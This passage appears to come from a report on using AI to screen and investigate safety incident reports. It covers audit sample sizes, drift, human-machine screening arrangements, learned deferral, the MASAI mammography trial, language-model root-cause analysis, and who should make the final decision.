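Once a system dismisses reports without human review, auditing a sample of them can reveal serious ones it missed. If one dismissed report in 10,000 is serious, the probability that a random sample of n contains none is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. At five minutes a report, reviewers would need 2,500 hours for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one serious report. A plant like Utility D, with 9,000 reports a year, would take more than three years to produce 30,000.

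Those figures hold only if auditors recognise a serious report when they read it. If they miss 30 percent of serious reports, as people did with the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment, the sample must grow to about 43,000. False alarms add work too. If auditors wrongly call 1 percent of minor reports serious, they will flag about 300 minor reports alongside the three serious ones expected in a sample of 30,000, and someone must reread all of them more closely.

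Sampling by risk can reduce the work. Many misses probably have severity scores just below the alert threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of dismissed reports contains 80 percent of the misses. One report in 1,250 in that tenth is then serious, so reviewing about 3,750 of them, an eighth of the original sample, gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one serious report.

The saving depends entirely on how well the score identifies misses. If the highest-scoring tenth contained only a tenth of the misses, auditors would again need to read 30,000 reports. Even in the favourable case, about one in 45,000 of the remaining reports is a miss. These misses may be the most worrying, because the system classed them as minor with high confidence. An audit should therefore include some randomly chosen low-scoring reports. Reading 3,000 of them without finding a miss would put an upper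 limit of about 0.1 percent on the share of misses in that group, so a sample of this size could reveal a large blind spot but would probably not reveal a small one.

To estimate the total number of misses, auditors must weight each miss they find. If they read one in 10 high-scoring reports and one in 100 of the rest, a miss in the first group represents about 10 misses and a miss in the second represents about 100.

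EPRI recommends eventually auditing 5 to 10 percent of automated reports, mixed into the normal work so that reviewers don't know which ones are audits. That percentage means little without the number of reports. Utility G receives about 20,000 reports a year and lets its system decide about a fifth of them, with a stated accuracy of 100 percent on severity. If staff re-read a tenth of those 4,000 reports and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.75 percent, or 30 reports a year with the wrong severity level.

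### When reports or the system change

All these calculations assume that future reports resemble the tested ones. Drift is a change in the reports, or in the right way to judge them, after testing. EPRI's guide gives several examples. A new mobile app might lead staff to write shorter descriptions. A reactor shutdown for maintenance might bring a surge in reports about equipment inside the containment building. A new procedure might make a condition serious that staff used to treat as minor.

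Drift makes a 15-year test partly self-defeating, because the oldest cases may describe equipment and rules that no longer exist. Updates to the system are also a problem, because results from an older version may not apply to the new one. EPRI describes quarterly or yearly retraining as common. A hospital with 20 serious cases a year sees five in a quarter, and even if the system misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be 45 percent. Rerunning old cases through each new version is still worthwhile, since it can quickly show whether the update has broken something that used to work.

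Software can compare incoming reports with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. Such tests mostly detect changes across the whole stream of reports, so three reports about a new type of pump would barely affect the result. EPRI therefore also recommends checking each report for novelty and sending unfamiliar ones to people. Neither check can detect a change in the rules if the reports look the same. People have to re-read reports under the current rules to detect that. After any known change, an organisation can temporarily audit more reports and let the system decide fewer.

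### Human reviewers are rarely tested either

EPRI reports that managers often refuse to automate a report if there is any risk of error, and argues that they should compare the system with the people now doing the work. This is a fair objection to requiring 300 cases without an error from a machine, since a hospital that does so has probably never required the same of its patient safety manager. If the people miss 10 percent of serious reports, insisting on proof that the machine misses less than 1 percent could keep a worse reviewer in place for 15 years.

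Hardly anyone knows how often human reviewers miss serious reports. The benchmark of 95 to 99 percent accuracy in EPRI's guide is anecdotal, and the guide elsewhere puts human error above 25 percent for the codes that staff use to track trends. Even a precise figure for overall accuracy would not show how many serious reports people miss.

The lack of human testing is a reason to test both the reviewers and the system. An organisation could plant the same archived serious reports in the reviewers' work and in the system's input, after removing anything added after they were filed. If reviewers miss 30 percent, as the radiologists did with planted mammograms, and the system misses 10 percent, about 60 varied cases would probably reveal the difference. An organisation with an archive could do this in a few months, but it would still need to check the result on new reports.

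There is some reason to hold an automated reviewer to a higher standard than human reviewers, because its blind spots affect every report it reads and the organisation has at least some experience of how its current process fails. This justifies requiring it to outperform people by some margin, but not requiring perfection. If the machine and the human reviewers perform within a few points of each other, no feasible test will show which is better. Managers would then do better to compare what happens after the machine misses an incident with what happens after a person does, including whether anyone else is likely to catch the miss.

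## Ways of dividing screening between people and machines

An organisation that cannot tell whether its reviewers or its system miss more serious reports can use both to screen. The rule for combining their answers may matter more than which of them is better. Depending on that rule, the same pair can miss 4 percent or 36 percent of serious reports.

### Four arrangements applied to the same reports

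Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, 100 of them serious. A person and a machine each miss 20 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flag 10 percent of the minor ones, and their errors are independent. A person working alone would read all 10,000 reports, miss 20 serious ones and raise 990 false alarms.

The most cautious way to save labour is to let the machine close only the reports it rates as most likely to be minor, while a person reads the rest. Some nuclear plants do this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a test on mammograms in which a strict threshold cut radiologists' reading by 17 percent and excluded 1 percent of the examinations with cancer. At those rates, the machine would close 1,700 of the 10,000 reports, including one serious one. The person would miss 20 percent of the other 99 serious reports, bringing the total to about 21 misses.

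A machine can also act as a filter, so that people read only the 1,070 reports it flags, of which 80 are serious. A serious report is caught only if both the machine and the reviewer flag it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so 36 percent are missed. False alarms fall to 99, because these also require both to flag the report. The actual miss rate may be a little lower, since people tend to miss fewer serious cases when these are more common. If reviewers missed only 10 percent of the flagged serious reports, misses would total 28. They could not fall below the 20 that the machine misses unless the organisation lowered the alert threshold.

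The person and the machine can both read every report, and either can escalate one. A serious report is then missed only if both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. This arrangement produces 1,881 false alarms and doesn't reduce how much the person has to read.

When the machine recommends and a person approves, the result depends on how the person settles disagreements between them. Of the 100 serious reports, both recognise 64, both miss 4, and they disagree about 32. Together they miss 4 reports if the person settles every disagreement correctly, 36 if the person settles them all wrongly, and 20 if the person gets half of them right, which is as many as either misses alone. The machine's advice therefore reduces misses only if the person settles more than half of these disagreements correctly, and automation bias makes that harder when the machine is wrong.

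| Arrangement | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Reports people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 990 | 10,000 |
| Machine closes only what it is confident is minor | 21 | 820 | 8,300 |
| People see only what the machine flags | 36 | 99 | 1,070 |
| Either can escalate | 4 | 1,881 | 10,000 |
| Machine recommends, person approves | 4 to 36 | 99 to 1,881 | 10,000 |

Letting either reader escalate results in 16 fewer misses and 891 more false alarms than relying on a person alone. Ignoring the cost of the software, this is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 56 times as much harm as a false alarm. The filter saves about 560 readings for each additional miss. At Utility D's cost of $112 a report, that saves roughly $62,500 per additional miss, plus the cost of 56 false alarms. A filter may therefore suit a stream in which the worst error delays a repair, but it is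 hard to justify where an error can kill someone.

### When both readers miss the same cases

Independence is a generous assumption because some serious reports are hard for everyone, such as one that describes a damaged scanner but leaves out the flying cylinder. If each reader misses 20 percent of the serious reports, and they miss q percent in common, "either can escalate" misses q percent and "both must agree" misses 40 − q percent.

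| Share of the person's misses that the machine also misses | Either can escalate | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 75% | 15% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

With complete overlap, the second reader adds nothing under either rule. The filter looks better as overlap grows, but only because more of the reports the machine loses are ones the person would have missed anyway.

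Breast screening provides some evidence of how large the overlap can be. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies of one AI system in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The tenth of mammograms that the system rated riskiest included 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening, but only 45 percent of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Suppose a machine with this pattern works beside a person who misses 20 of 100 serious cases. It would catch about 70 of the 80 that the person finds and 9 of the 20 that the person misses. Alone, the machine would miss about 21 percent of cases, close to the rate in the example, but the "either can escalate" rule would miss 11 cases instead of 4.

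Many of those shared misses were probably cancers that no reader could have seen, since only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Similarly, no combination of readers can find a hazard that a report doesn't mention. Finding it requires another source of information, such as the equipment's fault history or a call to the person who filed the report.

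Two human readers also miss some of the same cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second radiologist finds an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. If two radiologists each missed 20 percent of cancers independently and together found 5 per 1,000 women, roughly the Swedish rate, the second would find about 0.8 extra. An organisation that replaces its second human reader with a machine may therefore lose less independent checking than it expects.

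ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 58,344 women, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists in breast cancer screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, even if no radiologist had flagged it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. AI was at least as useful a second reader as a radiologist, and the consensus conference handled the extra flags from this rule.

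### How a system chooses which cases to pass on

Several of these arrangements need a system that can leave a case undecided. Engineers call this a reject option, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for it. The system is trained only on cases and their correct answers. It estimates the probability of each possible answer and passes the case on if the highest probability is below the confidence threshold.

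Raising the confidence threshold reduces machine errors but sends people more reports. When the system is 95 to 96 percent sure, it should be wrong 4 to 5 percent of the time. If raising the threshold from 95 to 96 percent sends people another 1,000 reports, it should therefore prevent 40 to 50 machine errors. Chow showed that an organisation could, in principle, use the number of reports sent to people at each threshold to work out the system's error rate without checking any answers. But this requires accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

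The reject option also ignores who receives the case. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent. The system's confidence is 90 percent on a report of a wrong dose, which the hospital's pharmacists would judge correctly 98 percent of the time. Its confidence is 75 percent on a report of a software fault, which the reviewers would judge correctly 60 percent of the time. Under the reject option, the system decides the dosing report and the reviewers decide the software report, so the less reliable of the two decides each case.

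Learning to defer addresses this problem. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on cases, correct answers and an expert's own decisions. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train the system to minimise

−log p(correct answer) − e × log p(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the system for giving probability to the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the expert judged correctly. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible system under this rule defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. An organisation can also add a charge for the expert's time, so that the system defers only when the expert is better by enough to justify it.

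One experiment used real people's labels for small photographs to simulate a typical person, who was right 95.2 percent of the time. With learned deferral, the person and system together were right 96.3 percent of the time, and the system decided about half the images alone.

Incident review seldom has the data to train a system to choose which reports to defer to reviewers. Training requires correct answers that are independent of the reviewers' decisions, and most archives contain only the decisions. If developers treat those decisions as correct, reviewers will appear never to be wrong, and the system will always defer to them unless training penalises it for using their time. Planted reports, a second panel's judgement or later events could supply independent answers, but only for a small share of reports.

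The method also assumes that the expert's reliability is constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their version of deferral tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and gives the machine more cases when that accuracy falls. It outperformed ordinary deferral in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted. A hospital could rarely use it, because nobody knows by the afternoon whether incidents were closed correctly that morning.

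### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to pass a case on: ambiguity, where the case could reasonably belong to either class, and novelty, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as a case unlike all or nearly all of the training data. Confidence scores are much better at revealing ambiguity than novelty, because a classifier's confidence mostly reflects how far a report lies from the boundary it has learned between serious and minor reports. A new kind of report can lie far from that boundary, and so get a high confidence score, even though it is also far from every past example.

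Suppose an update makes infusion pumps load settings from the wrong patient's record, and a nurse reports it in the same words staff use for hundreds of trivial computer problems. The system might classify the report as minor with 99 percent confidence and close it. Learned deferral would have the same weakness, because the system would also lack data on how well reviewers judge such reports.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this kind of failure in 16 image models trained to classify satellite and aerial images, to which they then added artificial cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the models remained so confident that a confidence threshold referred almost no images for review. Recalibrating the models on clear images did not help. At a medium level of cloud, the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images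 had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 40 percentage points both before and after recalibration.

Learned deferral has done no better. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3 percent of which showed glaucoma. When noise was added to the photographs, one of two learned methods consistently deferred to a person the images it would have classified correctly and kept those it got wrong. Even on ordinary photographs, it deferred mostly glaucoma cases, whether or not it would have misclassified them. Some methods that estimate uncertainty separately performed better. But on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, none of the models classified well enough for deferral to be worth testing.

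These are image classifiers, whereas a large language model may recognise an unfamiliar hazard from its general knowledge. Its stated confidence can still be far too high, as the calibration tests showed. Lehmann and colleagues suggest checking for novelty using a model's internal representation of a case instead of its confidence, but how well this would work is uncertain. Letting either reader escalate avoids much of the problem, because a person sees every report regardless of the system's confidence. An organisation that lets a system close reports alone has to rely on novelty checks and random audits.

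### The MASAI trial

The best test of dividing the work between radiologists and AI is MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7 percent of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to look at the image before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas. They made the final decision in every case, while the AI made recommendations and its score determined which cases a second radiologist read.

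*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on cancers that appeared in the two years after screening.

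| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading and almost no additional false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial shows that AI support was not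 much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

The rise in sensitivity also calls for caution, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have been discovered in that time. Finding them early may still have helped many of the women, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. An incident-review system could similarly appear more sensitive if it flagged more reports and reviewers counted them all as serious.

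Radiologists also often overruled the machine. It marked 655 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9 percent. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every examination. The study also covered only one country, one make of scanner and one AI system, with fairly experienced radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method.

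### Why most incident review cannot run such a trial

The MASAI trial needed 100,000 women for an 80 percent chance of showing that AI support did not raise interval cancers by more than a fifth, and its main result still rested on only 175 interval cancers. If a hospital has 20 serious incidents a year and its reviewers miss 20 percent of them, that is four misses a year, and it would take 44 years to reach 175.

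A national system such as England's has enough cases for a trial, but it would struggle to find the misses. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and a registry records the diagnosis. A wrongly closed report may lead to nothing for years, and when the fault recurs, staff may not connect it with the earlier report. Incident reports also affect one another. If reviewers in one half of a trial discover a faulty pump and the hospital withdraws it, missing the same fault in the other half does no harm, and the trial understates the difference between the two halves. MASAI also took almost five years from its first participant to final results, long enough for a supplier to replace the tested version several times.

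ScreenTrustCAD offers a more practical design. If a person and a machine each judge every report without seeing the other's answer, an organisation can later calculate what would have happened if the machine had filtered the reports, if it had closed only the high-confidence cases, or if either could have escalated a report. This takes fewer cases because every arrangement is compared on the same reports, but the organisation still needs to know the correct answer for each one. The design cannot test recommend-and-approve, because seeing the machine's advice changes what the person decides.

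### When a combination beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings mostly concern recommend-and-approve.

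They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decisions only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
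| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually helped people, but where the AI was the better judge, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In one study they describe, which used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both in classifying birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People judging hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI about a review, they too often made the wrong final choice.

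If an organisation must leave the decision with a person, the evidence favours giving that person a machine's advice, since the relevant comparison is with people working alone. An organisation that is free to choose should be more wary of adding human approval to a machine that is already more accurate than people, at least if it expects approval to reduce errors. It may have other reasons to keep the step, such as accountability. The experiments varied a great deal and mostly measured average performance. A person who lowers overall accuracy might still catch the few errors that matter most.

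Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, although physicians did benefit from traffic-light ratings in the later trial. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to support a conclusion. The experiments predate current models. If AI is now the better judge on more tasks, the pattern implies that human approval will more often lower accuracy.

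Newer evidence comes mainly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags findings in images. Reading an incident report requires more interpretation, so the benefit may not fully carry over. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. It advises against averaging the three results because the studies tested different arrangements. In PRAIM, a large non-randomised German study, the software could prompt radiologists to reconsider an examination they had already judged. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM's detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and that recalls were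 slightly lower with AI.

These gains are compatible with the meta-analysis, since MASAI, AI-STREAM and PRAIM compared AI support with people alone. ScreenTrustCAD also measured AI alone, which found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI plus one radiologist found 104 percent as many. Part of that advantage follows from the "either can escalate" rule, because a second reader who can only add flags can hardly reduce detection. The rule is attractive for the same reason wherever a miss does serious harm. A person who approves recommendations can persuade themselves to dismiss a correct warning, but under this rule the warning still gets a second look.

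## Investigating serious incidents and who must decide

Rules for combining a person's and a machine's answers are useful when applied to thousands of reports. An investigation, however, concerns one incident, often with incomplete evidence and no close precedent. Using AI there saves little labour, so it is worthwhile mainly if it makes the conclusion more accurate.

Investigators collect evidence, build a timeline, propose causes, judge which mattered and choose corrections. Researchers have tried AI on parts of each step, but mostly on evidence that someone else had already gathered.

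### What AI has done at each step

In the MRI case, investigators would have to interview the technician to learn that a physician's question had interrupted the safety checks. A model could not get this from the incident report alone. Collecting evidence is easier to automate where machines record it, as in computer security.

*Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review cyberattacks. The test used Windows event logs from a simulated attack in which someone guesses passwords until one works. A fixed script turned the logs into a table. The model found repeated failed logins followed closely by a successful one, and correctly classified the attack as password guessing. It then compared the organisation's security policy with a baseline of good practice. It reported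 that the policy allowed too many failed attempts before locking an account and required password changes too rarely.

Each finding cited the log entries and policy clauses behind it, which is good design for any investigation because a reviewer can check the finding. But Oh and colleagues tested the prototype on only one simulated attack of a familiar kind, and they did not measure accuracy or time saved, or compare the prototype with experts. The comparison with a baseline shows that the policy was laxer than recommended, but not that a stricter policy would have stopped the attack.

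Building a timeline from logs mostly means sorting timestamps. It is harder when two nurses remember events in different orders, and none of the tests described here scored a timeline built from conflicting accounts.

The most detailed test of the later steps comes from radiotherapy. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the descriptions of 19 published cases from an American incident-reporting system, but withheld the causes, lessons and recommendations written by a national panel of experts. The models had to produce a timeline, a cause-and-effect diagram, causal statements, lessons and corrective actions. Five medical physicists, two per case, then compared the models' analyses with the panel's, without knowing which model had written each one.

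Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall. On average, about 70 percent of the causes it listed matched the panel's report. Its average recall, which was meant to measure how much of the panel's list it recovered, was 80 percent. The physicists judged 92 percent of its causes to be correct, compared with 77 percent for OpenAI's o3. Results varied between cases, with a standard deviation of 26 points for Gemini's recall. Depending on the model, 11 to 61 percent of the analyses contained something fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate. All four models are now old, so current ones may do better.

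A fabricated detail is more dangerous in an investigation than in most writing because a team may base a correction on it. An investigator can recover more easily from "not enough evidence" than from a confident wrong cause, so it matters whether a model reports that it lacks evidence. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) tested this indirectly on software failures. For a system that could look up further information as it reasoned, 66 percent of wrong answers stated that there was too little information to name a cause. The figure was 32 percent for a model that reasoned without looking anything up, and 18 percent for one that was only given ten similar past incidents. Those incidents may have led the model to reuse one of their causes, which would be a particular risk where no close precedent exists.

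Judging causes means showing that the evidence supports one explanation better than another. In *G-SHARE*, Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model do this in stages, using prompts based on a nine-step guideline from the Chinese nuclear industry for diagnosing human error. The model extracts evidence from the report, reconstructs the event, attributes the error and chooses a category. A final step checks these answers for contradictions and repairs them. On real reports labelled by experts, this worked substantially better than asking for a diagnosis in one go. A reviewer can also check each stage for mistakes. But a consistent explanation can still be wrong, especially if the report left out the decisive fact.

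AI can also label the causes of many past incidents so that investigators can look for patterns. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025) did this for 254 incidents at one institution. They found statistically significant but weak links between an incident's severity and where in the treatment process it arose. Their statistical model's pseudo R², which measures how much better it fits than one that ignores the treatment process, was only 0.033, where 0 means no improvement. An investigator could therefore infer little about an incident's severity from where it arose.

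The evidence is weakest on how well models choose corrections. The physicists in the 2026 radiotherapy study rated whether the models' suggestions were reasonable and practical, but nobody carried them out, so the ratings show only that the suggestions sounded sensible. Finding out whether a correction works requires a trial. For example, the MRI team could move an oxygen cylinder past its new metal detector to see whether the alarm sounds.

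### What agreement with experts proves

Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, say that AI matched expert analysis "with over 90% accuracy" in the radiotherapy test. That figure appears to refer to the 92 percent of the causes Gemini identified that the physicists judged correct, whereas the overlap with the expert panel's report was 70 percent. Yunze Yang is an author of both the review and the study, so the review is not an independent assessment.

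The gap between 70 and 92 percent comes from causes that the physicists accepted but the panel's report did not include, about two in ten of those Gemini gave. Some may have been real causes that the panel overlooked or left out, in which case the model added something. Others may have been causes that are hard to reject, such as poor communication or inadequate training. Most incidents involve both to some degree, so a model can score well by listing them every time without explaining the specific incident.

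Wang and colleagues define recall as the number of the model's points that match something in the panel's report, divided by the number of causes in that report. Taken literally, this definition would give 80 percent to a model that restated one of five causes in four different ways. The physicists may have scored more sensibly than this, but the recall figure is not a reliable estimate of how many causes the model missed.

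The test also had no human score to compare with Gemini's, so nobody can tell whether 70 percent is good. A second panel analysing the same 19 descriptions might have matched the first panel's list more often than Gemini did, or less often. Experts often disagree about severity, as the radiation-oncology department's scores showed, and they have even more room to disagree about causes.

Even complete agreement would not show that the panel was right. An investigation's conclusion is a claim about what would have prevented the incident, and no one can rerun the incident to check it. As with severity grades, a model can score well by repeating the experts' biases, such as blaming individuals and overlooking staffing. The cases were also public, so the models may have seen the panel's answers during training.

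The study shows that a language model can read a finished account and suggest causes that specialists mostly find reasonable, which is enough to make it useful as a second opinion. To learn whether it improves investigations, researchers would need a harder test. They could take old incidents in which later evidence overturned the first conclusion, give the model only what investigators knew at the start, and see whether it requests the missing evidence. An organisation with a few such cases could run this test itself.

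### How an AI draft can narrow an investigation

A model's list may also affect the people who read it in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI-written safety analysis can make engineers less likely to think of anything it leaves out. The paper concerns hazard analysis, in which engineers try to foresee how a machine could cause harm. One of its examples is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit what happens when a user with dementia doesn't understand a warning. Engineers who start from that list may refine the entries on collisions and never consider that a user could misunderstand a warning.

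Siddique proposes four ways this happens. The AI's categories make other kinds of failure harder to think of. Reviewers spend most of their time checking what the AI wrote because, unlike searching for omissions, it has a clear end. When they do find something the AI missed, they doubt themselves and sometimes drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

The paper turns this into a formula. Let a be the share of hazards that the AI finds and h the share that a person would find alone. Let s be the share of that ability that survives the first three effects, and t the share of normal time that remains. If one person reviews an AI draft, the share of hazards found is

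a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

Siddique sets a at 65 percent and h at 85 percent. The AI's framing leaves 80 percent of possible failures easy to think of, reviewers keep 30 percent of their effort for independent searching, and they retain 70 percent of the findings that the AI lacks. Multiplying these last three figures gives s = 0.168. With t at 0.6, the person and the AI together find 68 percent of hazards, 17 points fewer than the 85 percent the person would find alone. If the person reviewed the draft with undiminished ability and full time, the two together would find about 95 percent.

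Siddique acknowledges that none of these values comes from measurements of safety engineers. The formula also multiplies the effects together, although the first two may partly be the same effect. It omits any benefit from the AI widening a person's thinking, as when an item on its list reminds an engineer of a related failure. The 68 percent figure therefore shows what could happen under pessimistic assumptions, not an estimate of what does happen.

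Some of the paper's comparisons are also uneven. Siddique reports that people and the AI find 88 percent when they work independently and then combine their lists, but that figure is for three people, while the 68 percent is for one. By the same formulas, three people reviewing an AI draft would find 73 percent. Removing the AI from the independent approach would lower the 88 percent by less than 0.2 points.

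Siddique's most practical alternative is for a person to complete an analysis first and then ask the AI what is missing. The paper puts this at 90 percent, assuming that the person has full time. The published comparison with an AI draft cuts the time by 40 percent for one arrangement and not the other. Applying the same time to each gives a different picture:

| Arrangement, with one person | Hazards found with full time | With 40 percent less time |
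|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, person reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Person drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Having the person start is much better than having the AI start when the investigation gets its full time, but the two orders are about equal on the shorter schedule, where both beat a person working alone. So under Siddique's assumptions, the benefit of starting without the AI depends on managers not using the AI as a reason to shorten the investigation. The paper makes a similar point when it warns about time pressure, but its headline figures obscure it.

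With the values above, the formula implies that the AI would have to find 84 percent of hazards by itself for a reviewed draft to match the work of a person alone. (The paper prints 74 percent, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A current model might reach that level on a familiar type of incident, but an organisation could not easily check whether it had done so on an unprecedented one.

The evidence for the general effect is better than the evidence for its size. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. In Kunar's experiments, people missed more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Neither study involved incident investigators, but they are probably affected too.

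An investigation team has weeks and handles few cases, so its members have time to follow the safer order. They could write down their own causes before asking the AI for gaps and for evidence against their preferred explanation. A team of six could also have one member work with the AI from the start while the others do not see its output. Both approaches take some time, but missing a cause could do far more harm than the delay.

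### Who should make the final decision

Someone must still accept a conclusion and commit money to a correction. A common view is that this must be a person. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives the example of Canada, where federal agencies that use high-risk AI must leave the final decision to a human. One argument for such a rule is that a person can take account of circumstances the system's designers did not foresee. Another is that a person can be held responsible. For example, a hospital director who refuses to buy metal detectors can be made to explain why, and can lose the job if the explanation is poor.

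Responsibility does not make a decision more accurate, however. A director who doesn't understand the analysis may sign it anyway, and one who overrules a better analysis may cause the next accident. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person usually worsened results where the AI performed better than the person. Defenders of human responsibility can reply that a director can own a decision without reworking every finding, by choosing to follow the system's advice, setting the conditions under which staff will follow it, and answering for that policy. This reply is convincing when the director has real control over the budget and the rules, but much weaker when the person who signs is a junior employee with ten minutes to decide and no power to delay.

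Some human-factors researchers would let a machine make a high-stakes decision only if it is clearly better at it than people. They argue that because training does little to remove automation bias, a human monitor offers little protection against a good system's rare errors. On this view, designers should divide a decision into parts, give the machine only the parts it handles almost perfectly, and leave people with demanding work on the rest. People stay alert when they use an obviously unreliable tool, so it can be safer than a fairly reliable one.

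With 20 serious incidents a year and no agreed answers, no feasible test could show that a machine is better at a whole investigation. But an organisation can still apply the standard to parts of one. It could establish that a machine is better at extracting times from equipment logs, because that task recurs thousands of times and has checkable answers, but not that it is better at judging why a technician skipped a step.

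This position also tends to treat "better than people" and "almost perfect" as the same standard. A machine can be far from perfect and still miss fewer serious faults than the people now doing the work, so requiring near-perfection makes sense only where those people already do the work well.

Green doubts that required human approval protects anyone. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and rules for two disputed risk-assessment tools, and concludes from research on the use of algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Such policies can therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its errors onto the employee who approved them.

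Green would keep people involved but require an agency to first justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the system. The agency should not use the algorithm without enough evidence that oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

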